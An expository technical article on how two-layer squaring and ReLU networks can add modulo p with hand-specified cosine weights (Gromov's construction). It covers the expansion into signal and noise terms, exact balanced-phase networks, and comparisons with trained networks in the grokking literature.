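# Hand-specified cosine weights for modular addition in two-layer networks, and how closely trained networks match them

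## The task, the network and the two questions

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p, the modulus. Small neural networks can learn it from examples, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm the network computes. The task suits that purpose because a complete solution is short enough to write down. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives one such solution, a formula that sets every weight of a small network to a cosine value so that the network adds modulo p without training. Researchers have since compared these weights with the ones that training produces.

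### Adding on a clock

Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. The ordinary sum is 14, and the clock keeps only the remainder after division by 12. In symbols the task is

(n, m) → (n + m) mod p,

where n and m are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. The clock has p = 12. Most experiments use a prime such as 97 or 113, though Gromov's formula does not need one. With p = 97, the numbers 60 and 50 give 13. There are p² ordered pairs of inputs, 9,409 of them for p = 97, so the whole task fits in a square table of answers.

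Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in the position that belongs to the number. The two lists joined end to end make an input of 2p entries. Nothing in this coding marks 5 as the neighbour of 4, or 96 as larger than 2. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) proposed small tables of this kind as a test bed. It pointed out that, for a prime p, adding modulo p − 1 and multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p are the same task for the network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. The weights therefore have to encode the circular order of the numbers, whether a person sets them or training does.

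### The network

The network has one hidden layer of N neurons (N is its width) and computes

f(n, m) = W(U e_n + V e_m)².

Here e_n and e_m are the one-hot vectors, U and V are matrices with N rows and p columns, and W has p rows and N columns. The quadratic activation squares each hidden neuron's value separately. The network has no biases (added constants). Gromov also divides by constants that depend on the width and the input size, but these rescale all the outputs equally and don't change the answer.

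Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector just picks out one of its columns, so the calculation is mostly looking things up. Neuron k finds the n-th number in its first list, U[k, n], and the m-th number in its second list, V[k, m]. It adds the two and squares the result. The score for each candidate answer q, called its logit, is then a weighted sum over neurons:

logit(q) = Σ_k W[q, k] · (U[k, n] + V[k, m])².

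The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, two for the inputs and one for the output, so a network with N neurons has 3Np parameters (74,496 for p = 97 and N = 256). These lists completely describe the network, whether it is hand-built or trained.

Two variations are common, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use both in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They use the same list for both inputs, so that U = V. They also run most of their experiments with ReLU, a more common activation that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and use the quadratic activation mainly for theory.

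### Why the neurons square

Without the square, each logit would have the form a_q(n) + b_q(m), however many neurons the network had, and no such network gets the whole table right. For p = 2 the task is the exclusive-or function (XOR), the textbook example, dating back to Minsky and Papert's 1969 critique, of a function that a single linear layer cannot compute. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the proof in four inequalities. A linear rule with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would need b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, which contradicts the last.

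A similar argument works for every p. It compares the total logit of the correct answer over all p² pairs with the total logit of the answer that is always one too high. For a fixed n, each of these answers takes every value q exactly once as m runs through its range, so the part of the logit that depends on n contributes the sum of a_q(n) over all n and q to both totals. By the same reasoning, the part that depends on m also contributes equally to both. The two logits are therefore equal on average, so the correct one cannot be larger on every pair. Constants added at the output would not help, since they add the same amount to both totals.

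Squaring breaks this deadlock because

(u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv.

The first two terms still depend on one input each, so they are useless for the reason just given. The third is a function of n times a function of m, which is the kind of product the task needs. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) shows this by writing modular addition as a cyclic convolution, in which entry q of the answer is the sum over s of x_s · y_(q−s). Here x and y are the two one-hot inputs, and the subscripts wrap round at p. Only the term with s = n can be non-zero, and it equals 1 when q = n + m modulo p. The network in that paper multiplies its two inputs directly, while a squaring network gets the same product but also produces u² and v².

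Squaring makes it easy to build a crude solution in which every pair (a, b) has its own neuron. That neuron has a 1 at position a in the first input list, a 1 at position b in the second, a 1 at position a + b in the output list, and zeros everywhere else. It outputs 4 when both numbers match, 1 when only one does and 0 otherwise. The correct answer therefore always scores 4, and every wrong answer scores 2. However, this takes 9,409 neurons at p = 97 and only stores the table of answers in another form. If the neurons for some pairs are left out, the correct answer on those pairs scores 0, lower than almost every other answer.

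*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a much more efficient method, in which a network with circular features can multiply phases instead of storing all p² pairs.

### Waves on p points

A cosine on the numbers j = 0, 1, …, p − 1 is a list of the form

w[j] = A · cos(2πfj/p + φ).

The amplitude A is the height of the wave. The frequency f is the number of full periods it completes as j goes once round from 0 back to 0, and it has to be a whole number if the wave is to join up with itself. (The letter is the customary one and has nothing to do with the network function f(n, m).) The phase φ shifts the wave sideways. On seven points, with A = 1 and φ = 0, three such waves look like this:

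| j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| f = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| f = 5 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The last two rows are identical because the list only has values at the points, and a wave of frequency 5 oscillates faster only between them. The angle 2π(p − f)j/p differs from −2πfj/p by whole turns, and a cosine does not change when its angle changes sign, so frequency p − f with phase φ gives the same list as frequency f with phase −φ. For real weights, the frequencies from 1 to p − 1 therefore pair off, leaving (p − 1)/2 different ones when p is odd: 3 for p = 7, 48 for p = 97, and 56 for p = 113. When p is even, as on the clock, the frequency p/2 has no partner and gives a list that alternates between two values.

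Every list of p real numbers is a sum of one constant and one cosine at each of these frequencies. For odd p the count comes out right, since a constant plus (p − 1)/2 amplitudes and as many phases makes p numbers. The discrete Fourier transform finds them. For each frequency it computes

ŵ[f] = Σ_j w[j] · e^(−2πifj/p),

a complex number whose length, times 2/p, is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. The amplitudes taken together are the spectrum of the list. Since any list at all has such a decomposition, the fact that a neuron's weights have one is no evidence of anything. What would be evidence is a spectrum with a single large entry. Random weights have theirs spread over all the frequencies, and a statistic called the inverse participation ratio puts a number on the difference.

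Cosines suit this task for a reason that is easiest to see on the clock face. The angle 2πfj/p places each number j on a circle, and adding two numbers adds their angles. If the sum passes p, the angle gains f complete turns, which make no difference to a cosine, so the remainder takes care of itself. Moreover,

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

and each term on the right is a product of a function of the first number and a function of the second. That is the kind of term a squaring neuron can supply.

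### Grokking, and where the formula came from

The formula came out of research on a puzzle about training. Power and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It was close to perfect on that half in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to reach the same level. They used the word grokking for this sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training examples. Before the rise, the network resembled the look-up network with missing neurons, which is perfect on the pairs it stores but very poor on the others.

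Grokking disappears if the model size, the amount of data or the weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero during training) is wrong, according to an interactive article by the research group Google PAIR. Accounts differ on whether weight decay or another form of regularization is necessary. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found no grokking in their transformers without regularization. Gromov got it from plain gradient descent with no regularization, and the million-step run of Power and colleagues also used no weight decay. It seems safest to treat weight decay as very helpful but not required.

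Power and colleagues had already seen a hint of what the networks were learning when they plotted the output weights of one trained on modular addition. The numbers fell on a ring, with each number joined to the one 8 steps after it. In August 2022, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum worked out the algorithm used by a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. The transformer turned each input into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combined them by the identity above, and gave each candidate q a logit built from cosines of n + m − q, which all peak when q is the right answer.

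Nanda and colleagues later tested this account in detail. Their main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. When they replaced the logits with that sum, the test error fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is strong evidence about that transformer, but a transformer has attention heads and a separate embedding, and the description fits what the network computes without specifying its individual weights.

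Gromov's January 2023 paper replaced the transformer with the two-layer network above, in which one can follow the algebra from input to logit by hand. It gave an explicit cosine for each of a neuron's three lists of weights.

### Do the weights work, and does training find them?

Gromov also presented the result to the American Physical Society that March, in a talk titled *A simple model for Grokking modular arithmetic*. One sentence of the abstract (Gromov, 2023) contains two claims that need different evidence, namely that the weights solve modular addition and that gradient descent finds them.

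The first question is whether the hand-written weights compute modular addition correctly. Algebra can answer part of this, and the rest can be checked by running all p² pairs through the network and counting the correct answers. Because there is no training set, the network cannot have memorised the answers. The result can still depend on the width and the choice of phases.

The second question is whether trained networks use these weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not discover Fourier features just because they can represent modular addition. The look-up network, for example, is another solution. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with one hidden neuron and found that training need not end at a single frequency. The neuron can die, or it can stay active and memorise one entry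 of the table. A single neuron cannot solve the task, so this result is weak evidence about wide networks, but it shows that training does not always turn every neuron into a cosine.

Trained weights can also match the formula only partly. A neuron might have the right frequency but the wrong wave shape. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) reports this for networks with ReLU activations, whose input weights look more like square waves. A neuron might also have clean cosines whose phases are not related as the formula requires. Even if the weights match the formula closely, the network's accuracy could depend on the part that does not match. Testing this requires changing the weights and running the network again.

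## The weight formula and why it adds

Gromov's formula gives each hidden neuron a frequency f and two input phases, α and β. These three numbers determine all 3p of the neuron's weights. For the network with p = 97 and 256 neurons, 768 numbers determine all 74,496 weights.

### The weights of one neuron

The neuron's three lists of weights are

- from the first number n: cos(2πfn/p + α)
- from the second number m: cos(2πfm/p + β)
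- to the candidate answer q: cos(2πfq/p + α + β).

All three waves have the same frequency, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases (the phase-sum rule). Gromov draws α and β for each neuron independently and uniformly at random around the circle, which makes this the random-phase construction.

It helps to look at one neuron before doing any algebra. Take p = 97, f = 1 and α = β = 0. The output weights are then cos(2πq/97), which is highest at q = 0. The squared sum of the two input weights takes these values for four input pairs:

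| Pair (n, m) | Sum modulo 97 | Squared value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.00 |
| (48, 49) | 0 | 4.00 |
| (24, 73) | 0 | 0.001 |
| (0, 24) | 24 | 1.03 |

The neuron's contribution to the logits is this squared value times the output wave. A square is never negative, so the contribution always peaks at q = 0, and the inputs change only the height of the peak. A single neuron therefore cannot add, but a network can because its neurons' contributions peak at different answers and the inputs determine which contributions are large.

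The phase-sum rule makes contributions to the correct output large. A neuron's squared value is greatest when the angles 2πfn/p + α and 2πfm/p + β are both near 0 or both near π. In either case, 2πf(n + m)/p is close to −(α + β), up to whole turns. The output weight is highest where 2πfq/p equals −(α + β), so the neuron's largest contributions go to pairs whose sum is an output where this weight is at or near its maximum.

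The last two rows of the table show why this isn't enough. With x and y for the two input angles,

(cos x + cos y)² = (1 + cos(x + y)) · (1 + cos(x − y)).

The factor with x + y is the useful one, but the factor with x − y removes the neuron's contribution for (24, 73) even though the sum is right. Other neurons with the same frequency and different phases have to make up for this. He et al. factor their neurons in a similar way, and repeat an earlier description of the x − y factor as the strategy's "Achilles' heel".

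### Nine waves from one square

The full expansion needs only one identity, used twice:

cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A − B) + ½ cos(A + B).

Write θ for 2πf/p, the angle by which the wave advances from one number to the next, and let

x = θn + α, y = θm + β, z = θq + α + β.

Squaring the sum of the two input weights gives

(cos x + cos y)² = cos² x + cos² y + 2 cos x · cos y
= 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

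The output weight cos z then multiplies each of these five terms. The constant 1 becomes cos z, and each of the others splits in two:

- ½ cos 2x · cos z = ¼ cos(2x − z) + ¼ cos(2x + z)
- ½ cos 2y · cos z = ¼ cos(2y − z) + ¼ cos(2y + z)
- cos(x + y) · cos z = ½ cos(x + y − z) + ½ cos(x + y + z)
- cos(x − y) · cos z = ½ cos(x − y − z) + ½ cos(x − y + z).

When we put the numbers and phases back in, the phases in the x + y − z term cancel, since α + β − (α + β) = 0, and the term becomes ½ cos(θ(n + m − q)). The phases don't fully cancel in any other term. The table lists all nine terms and the answer q at which each would peak for every frequency if its phase were zero.

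| Term | Coefficient | Phase left over | Peak without the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(θ(n + m − q)) | ½ | none | n + m |
| cos(θq + α + β) | 1 | α + β | 0 |
| cos(θ(n + m + q) + 2(α + β)) | ½ | 2(α + β) | −(n + m) |
| cos(θ(n − m + q) + 2α) | ½ | 2α | m − n |
| cos(θ(m − n + q) + 2β) | ½ | 2β | n − m |
| cos(θ(2n − q) + α − β) | ¼ | α − β | 2n |
| cos(θ(2m − q) + β − α) | ¼ | β − α | 2m |
| cos(θ(2n + q) + 3α + β) | ¼ | 3α + β | −2n |
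| cos(θ(2m + q) + α + 3β) | ¼ | α + 3β | −2m |

The coefficients correctly add up to 4, since (1 + 1)² · 1 = 4 when every cosine equals 1. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the same expansion with the phase-sum rule already inserted.

The top row is the signal. The other eight rows are unwanted, and together they are larger than the signal. The wave in the second row alone has twice the signal's amplitude.

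### What the output phase selects

To add correctly, the network needs suitable phases as well as frequencies. If every phase is zero, each of the nine terms produces a peak when summed over the frequencies. The tallest peak is at q = 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. The phases must keep the peak at n + m and spread out the others.

Suppose the output phase is some number γ, not yet tied to α and β. The term that peaks at n + m is then

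½ cos(θ(n + m − q) + α + β − γ),

and it loses its phase when γ = α + β. This is how Gromov arrives at the rule. Other choices of γ free other terms. With γ = α − β, the wave that peaks at n − m is free of phases, and the network subtracts, just as well as it would have added. With γ = 2α the surviving wave peaks at 2n, with only half the strength. The input weights are the same in all of these networks, so the relation between input and output phases determines which operation they perform.

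The effect of breaking the phase rule depends on how the output phases are wrong. If they are random and independent of the input phases, the signal becomes a ninth unwanted term and no answer stands out. If each neuron's output phase is off by an amount proportional to its frequency, so that γ = α + β + 2πfc/p for a fixed whole number c, the peak stays sharp but moves to n + m − c. The network's answer is then off by the same amount on every pair.

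If a neuron's phases miss the rule by an angle δ, its signal at the correct answer falls from ½ to ½ cos δ. The signal drops by 1.5% at 10 degrees, by half at 60 degrees, and to zero at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, the neuron lowers the correct logit. Small phase errors therefore reduce the signal only slightly, which matters when comparing the rule with trained weights, whose phases are never perfect. In He and colleagues' analysis of training, which covers shared input weights and small initial values, the same cosine governs how fast a frequency's amplitude grows.

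### Adding up the frequencies

A single frequency gives a signal that is highest at the correct answer, but only slightly. At p = 97 and f = 1, the signal is 0.5 at the correct q and 0.499 at the two neighboring answers. When p is not prime, some frequencies give different answers exactly the same signal. On the clock, with p = 12 and f = 4, this happens to answers three hours apart, because 4 · 3/12 is a whole turn.

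Using all the frequencies solves both problems. Let d = n + m − q be the distance from the correct answer. For odd p, with one neuron at each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, the signals add up to

Σ_f ½ cos(2πfd/p) = (p − 1)/4 if d = 0 modulo p, and −¼ otherwise.

When d = 0, every cosine is 1. For any other d, the angles 2πfd/p for f = 0, 1, …, p − 1 are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The f = 0 term is 1, so the remaining terms add up to −1. Frequencies f and p − f contribute equally, so frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 add up to −½, and the factor ½ in the signal makes this −¼. At p = 97, the 48 neurons together give 24 at the correct answer and −0.25 at each of the other 96. Gromov calls this spike a modular delta function.

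A network can do modular addition with fewer frequencies, as the five-frequency transformer did. But in ablations with a fixed number of neurons, He and colleagues found that the gap between the correct logit and the rest was largest when the neurons covered every frequency and their phases were evenly spread.

### Random phases and the square root of N

The signal grows in proportion to the width N, because every neuron contributes exactly ½ to the correct logit. The eight unwanted terms grow more slowly. If α and β are independent and uniform on the circle, each combination in the table, including 2α and 3α + β, is also uniform, so its cosine averages zero. Each unwanted term is therefore a sum of N independent numbers with mean zero, and the typical size of such a sum is proportional to √N.

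Gromov's own argument is brief. He notes that these sums are much smaller than N for any appreciable width, and drops them. The expansion makes it easy to say how much smaller. A cosine with a random phase has variance ½, so a term with coefficient c has variance c²/2. Terms with different phases are uncorrelated, except for those with α − β and β − α. At the correct answer these two are equal and combine into one cosine with coefficient ½. The unwanted part of one neuron's contribution to the correct logit then has variance

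½ + 3 · ⅛ + 2 · 1/32 + ⅛ = 17/16.

The wave with coefficient 1 contributes ½ to the variance for each neuron. The three terms with coefficient ½ contribute ⅛ each, the terms with 3α + β and α + 3β contribute 1/32 each, and the combined pair contributes the last ⅛, for a total of 17/16. For N neurons, the standard deviation is therefore about 1.03 √N, while the signal is N/2. Quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the ratio of signal to standard deviation. At N = 256 the signal is 128 and the standard deviation is about 16, and at N = 1,024 they are 512 and about 33.

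Almost half of this noise, 8/17 of the variance, comes from the term cos(θq + α + β). This term does not depend on n or m, so it shifts each answer's logit by the same amount for every input pair, raising some and lowering others. The remaining terms change with the inputs, and Gromov's plots of the q = 6 logit for p = 97 show traces of them. In Fourier space, the hand-written weights give a strong peak for n + m = 6 and weak ones for 2n = 6, 2m = 6 and m − n = 6.

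Gromov calls the solution approximate because of this leftover noise. The outputs approach a perfect spike as N grows, so the test loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Doshi and colleagues put the error at order 1/√N. The network can answer every input correctly while its outputs are still far from a perfect spike, because the correct logit only has to be the highest. The width needed for this has to be found by experiment.

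Gromov had no proof for activations other than the square, although he found that the same weights work with ReLU at a larger width. Two later papers supply one. Swaroop and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* each average a ReLU neuron's contribution over all values of α and β, and both arrive at

(4/(3π²)) · cos(2πf(n + m − q)/p).

The wave is the same as for the squaring neuron, but its amplitude is about 0.135 instead of ½. Swaroop also gives the variance at the correct answer as about 0.232, so the signal-to-noise ratio per neuron is 0.28, compared with 0.49 for the squaring neuron from the figures above. Since the ratio for the whole network grows with √N, a ReLU network should need to be about three times as wide to do as well as a squaring network.

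The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also bounds the probability of error. For odd prime p and any choice of non-zero frequencies, it shows that a ReLU network with N neurons answers a given pair correctly with probability at least

1 − 2p · exp(−NΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p)).

This settles what happens in the limit, but it is of little use for networks that anyone would build. At p = 97 the bound is below zero, and therefore uninformative, until N reaches about 4.7 billion. It is this weak because it has to cover the worst case, in which all the neurons share one frequency and the nearest wrong answer scores barely lower than the right one. If every frequency occurs equally often, the same inequality becomes informative at about 20,000 neurons, which is still very conservative.

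### Which frequencies the neurons get

In Gromov's formula, neuron k has frequency k. At p = 97 there are only 48 different non-zero frequencies, so neurons 49 to 96 repeat them in reverse order (neuron 49 has the same frequency as neuron 48, and neuron 96 the same as neuron 1). Neuron 97 has frequency 0, and then the sequence starts again. A wider network therefore has no new frequencies, only more copies of each with different random phases. Gromov describes the extra width as redundancy that improves the cancellation.

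The nonzero frequencies occur equally often only at certain widths. For p = 97, these are 48, 96 and 97, then 145, 193 and 194, and so on. With 256 neurons, frequencies 1 to 34 occur five times each, frequencies 35 to 48 six times each, and frequency 0 twice. A neuron of frequency 0 has the same output weight for every q, so it shifts all the logits equally and doesn't affect the answer.

Gromov writes the summed signal as N/2 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. This holds exactly only when N is a multiple of p. At other widths an incomplete cycle is left over, which gives the wrong answers a little signal too. Swaroop proves that the sum of cosines producing this extra signal never exceeds p − 1 in absolute value at any width, so the correct answer gets the largest signal once the network is wide enough. The true maximum is much lower. At p = 97, no wrong answer gets a signal above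 7.5, which is small compared with the correct answer's 128 in a network of 256 neurons but matters a good deal in a narrow one. With 24 neurons, frequencies 25 to 48 are missing, and the answers next to the correct one get a signal of 7.5, compared with 12 for the correct answer.

Swaroop also drew the frequencies at random instead of taking them from the index, and got the same results. The exact assignment seems not to matter as long as the frequencies are spread evenly.

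Doshi and colleagues write the formula in a form that is closer to what one would look for in a trained network. They put the neurons in a random order, since the order of hidden neurons has no effect on the output and there is no reason for the fifth neuron of a trained network to have frequency 5. They also rescale the weights. With Gromov's normalisation the correct logit approaches 1/(4p), or 1/388 at p = 97, while the target in training is 1. If all three lists have amplitude A, the signal at the correct answer is A³ · N/2, and this equals 1 when

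A = (2/N)^(1/3).

For 256 neurons the amplitude is about 0.2. The paper gives the exponent as −1/3, but the minus sign must be a slip, because the expansion in its appendix starts with the factor 2/N, which only the positive exponent gives. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a follow-up for sums of more than two numbers, gives the general formula with a positive exponent.

### Complex weights

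Most of the unwanted terms exist because the weights are real. A cosine is half the sum of e^(iφ) and e^(−iφ), two numbers that turn round the circle in opposite directions, and every multiplication mixes the two. Gromov's appendix gives a version with complex weights that turn one way only:

- from the first number: e^(i(θn + α))
- from the second number: e^(i(θm + β))
- to the answer: e^(−i(θq + α + β)).

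Squaring the sum of the input weights gives e^(2i(θn + α)) + e^(2i(θm + β)) + 2e^(i(θ(n + m) + α + β)). After multiplication by the output weight, three terms are left where there used to be nine:

2e^(iθ(n + m − q)) + e^(i(θ(2n − q) + α − β)) + e^(i(θ(2m − q) + β − α)).

The first term is the signal, and the only unwanted terms are those with a phase difference. Random phases would suppress them as before, but adding a second neuron for each frequency removes them completely. This neuron's first phase is α + π instead of α, so by the phase-sum rule its output phase also increases by π. The signal has no phase, so it stays the same, while α − β and β − α both shift by π, which reverses the sign of both unwanted terms. The two neurons together give exactly 4e^(iθ(n + m − q)).

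In terms of weights, the second neuron is a copy of the first with the signs of one input list and the output list reversed. If u, v and w are the three weights that a given n, m and q pick out, then

(u + v)² · w + (−u + v)² · (−w) = 4uvw.

The squared terms for the individual inputs cancel, leaving the product of the two inputs. With two neurons at each frequency from 0 to p − 1, the logits are 4p at the correct answer and exactly 0 at every other answer. For p = 97, this requires 194 complex neurons and does not depend on a lucky choice of phases.

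The identity also holds for real weights, but the product 4uvw is then 4 cos x · cos y · cos z, which is still a sum of four waves. The sign change removes five of the eight unwanted terms and leaves the three with phases 2(α + β), 2α and 2β, so exact cancellation with real weights requires more than two neurons per frequency.

### Functions other than addition

The same derivation works for any functions f₁(n) and f₂(m) in place of n and m. If the first list holds cos(2πf·f₁(n)/p + α) and the second holds cos(2πf·f₂(m)/p + β), the spike is at f₁(n) + f₂(m), and the output weights do not change. Gromov's example is n² + m². He also covers F(f₁(n) + f₂(m)) when F is invertible, by relabelling the answers. This fails for (n + m)², because a non-zero square has two roots and the output list can use only one of them, so the hand-written network gets about 51% of the pairs right. Gromov had no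 formula for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* later supplied one for prime p by renaming the non-zero numbers so that multiplication becomes addition modulo p − 1, and by treating 0 separately.

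## Exact sums at finite width: choosing the phases, and sharing the input weights

In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian objects that Gromov's solution assumes infinite width. Tian instead constructs networks that are exact with a few neurons per frequency. The objection applies to Gromov's random phases but not to the weight formula, which leaves the phases α and β free. With well-chosen phases, all eight unwanted terms cancel in a fairly narrow network.

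### Seven conditions on the phases

All the neurons at one frequency have the same angle θ, so an unwanted term differs from neuron to neuron only in its phase. Take the term that peaks at 2n. Summed over the neurons k at that frequency, it is the real part of

¼ e^(iθ(2n − q)) · Σ_k e^(i(α_k − β_k)).

If the sum on the right is zero, the term vanishes for every n and every q. Each e^(i·phase) can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase. The sum is zero when the arrows, laid end to end, lead back to the start.

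The same condition, with the appropriate phase, removes each of the other unwanted terms. There are eight terms but only seven conditions, because α − β and β − α give mirror-image arrows. The arrows must cancel for each of these phases:

α + β, 2(α + β), 2α, 2β, α − β, 3α + β, α + 3β.

The conditions don't involve p, the frequency or the inputs, so phases that work at one frequency work at every frequency and for any modulus. Random phases meet the conditions only on average, so they leave noise.

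### Six neurons per frequency

Six neurons at each frequency can meet all seven conditions. One choice of phases is

α = 2πt/6, β = 8πt/6, for t = 0, 1, …, 5.

From one neuron to the next, α advances by 60° and β by 240°. Each of the seven phases therefore advances by a fixed amount, which the table gives as a multiple of 60°. A full turn is six times 60°, so only the multiple's remainder after division by 6 matters.

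| Phase | Step | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| α + β | 5 | 5 |
| 2(α + β) | 10 | 4 |
| 2α | 2 | 2 |
| 2β | 8 | 2 |
| α − β | −3 | 3 |
| 3α + β | 7 | 1 |
| α + 3β | 13 | 1 |

A remainder of 0 would make all six arrows point the same way. With any other remainder they spread evenly over two, three or six directions and cancel. Only the signal survives, and the six neurons together contribute exactly

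3 cos(2πf(n + m − q)/p).

This balanced-phase construction is a special case of a family that Tian found by treating networks as objects that can be multiplied. Multiplying two small groups of neurons means pairing every neuron in one group with every neuron in the other and adding their phases. The arrow sum of the product is the product of the two arrow sums, so it is zero if either group's sum is zero. Three neurons with α = β = 0°, 120° and 240° meet every condition except the one for α − β, and a pair with phases (0°, 0°) and (180°, 0°) meets the α − β condition. The product of these two groups is the six neurons above, which therefore meet every condition.

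Tian proves that one or two neurons per frequency can never be enough. In fact six is the minimum for neurons of equal amplitude that obey the phase-sum rule. To see this, write s for e^(i(α + β)) and d for e^(i(α − β)). The seven conditions then become

Σ s = 0, Σ s² = 0, and Σ d·s^j = 0 for j = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2.

If there are five neurons or fewer, s takes at most five different values, and some combination of its five powers equals 1 at any chosen value and 0 at the others. The numbers d must therefore add up to zero separately among the neurons that share an output phase, which takes at least two neurons per phase. The conditions on s and s² also require at least three different output phases, because with only two, the arrows for s would have to be opposite, and those for s² would then point the same way and could not cancel. Three phases with two neurons each require at least six neurons,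 which contradicts the assumption of five or fewer.

### A worked example with p = 5

For n = 3 and m = 4, the correct answer is 2. At frequency 1, each increase of 1 advances the angle by 72°. The table gives the squared value of each of the six neurons and what it adds to the logits for q = 2 and q = 3. The totals come from unrounded values.

| t | α | β | Output phase | Squared value | Adds to q = 2 | Adds to q = 3 |
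|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 60° | 240° | 300° | 0.76 | 0.08 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 120° | 120° | 240° | 2.50 | 2.29 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 240° | 240° | 120° | 1.17 | −0.12 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 300° | 120° | 60° | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 3 | 0.93 |

The neurons' contributions add up to a cosine, but no single neuron's contributions look much like that cosine. The neuron with t = 4 favours the wrong answer, 3. The squared values add up to 6 for every pair of inputs, because the same conditions remove every term in the squares that depends on n and m.

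For p = 5 there are two frequencies, and six neurons at each give these logits:

| q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −2.43 | 0.93 | 3 | 0.93 | −2.43 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.93 | −2.43 | 3 | −2.43 | 0.93 |
| Both | −1.5 | −1.5 | 6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

One more neuron removes the offset of −1.5. It has the constant weight ½ in both input lists and 1.5 in the output list, so it adds 1.5 to every logit. The network then gives 7.5 at the correct answer and exactly 0 at the others. Tian's networks omit this neuron because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss in that paper.

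For any odd p, the construction in this example uses 3(p − 1) neurons, which is 288 at p = 97. The logits are 3(p − 1)/2 at the correct answer and −1.5 elsewhere. An even p also has the frequency p/2, for which Tian adds two neurons. The twelve-hour clock therefore takes 32 neurons, with six at each frequency from 1 to 5 and two at frequency 6.

### Other exact networks

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, use eight neurons per frequency. Their construction is longer but perhaps easier to check. Write c and s for the cosine and sine of 2πf/p times the number in the subscript. The eight neurons come in four pairs, which square

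c_n ± c_m, s_n ± s_m, s_n ± c_m and c_n ± s_m.

Subtracting the squares within a pair leaves four times a product, as it did for the complex weights. The four products combine into

4(c_n c_m − s_n s_m) = 4 cos(2πf(n + m)/p)
4(s_n c_m + c_n s_m) = 4 sin(2πf(n + m)/p).

The output weights multiply the upper line by c_q and the lower one by s_q, and the sum is 4 cos(2πf(n + m − q)/p). (The paper's identity for this last step has a minus sign where it needs a plus, but its output weights are right.) Since a sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn and all eight neurons satisfy the phase-sum rule, this is Gromov's formula with every phase a multiple of 90°.

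Mohamadi and colleagues use all the frequencies from 0 to p − 1, which takes 8p neurons, and note that 4p are enough for odd p. They needed this network for a proof about how many training examples suffice, where it mattered that no weight is larger than 1 for any p. In a wider network, they copy the neurons and shrink the weights, so the largest weight is even smaller.

The main theorem on modular addition in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) assumes a width of at least 4(p − 1), and its proof describes a network of exactly that width, which is also eight neurons per frequency. The paper calls its construction a special case of Gromov's scheme, which describes the relationship more fairly than Tian's remark about infinite width.

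Tian also has a narrower exact network, with a width of 2p. It has six neurons at one frequency and only four at each of the others. One set of four has the phases (α, β) = (0°, 0°), (90°, −90°), (0°, −90°) and (90°, 180°). These meet six of the seven conditions and fail the one for α + β, which leaves the unwanted wave

2√2 cos(2πfq/p − 45°).

This wave depends only on the candidate answer, so a fixed correction to each logit can remove it. The six neurons at the remaining frequency supply the correction. Their squared values always add up to 6, so adding the same list of numbers to all six output lists changes the logits by six times that list, whatever the inputs. At p = 97 the width is then 194 instead of 288, but six of the neurons have output weights that mix many frequencies. A network can therefore add exactly even if some of its neurons are not clean cosines.

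### How many frequencies?

One frequency already gives the right answer for every p above 2. With six balanced neurons at frequency 1, the logit is 3 cos(2π(n + m − q)/p), which is highest at q = n + m. Six hidden neurons can thus answer all 9,409 pairs at p = 97 correctly, although only just. The margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, is

3(1 − cos(2π/p)),

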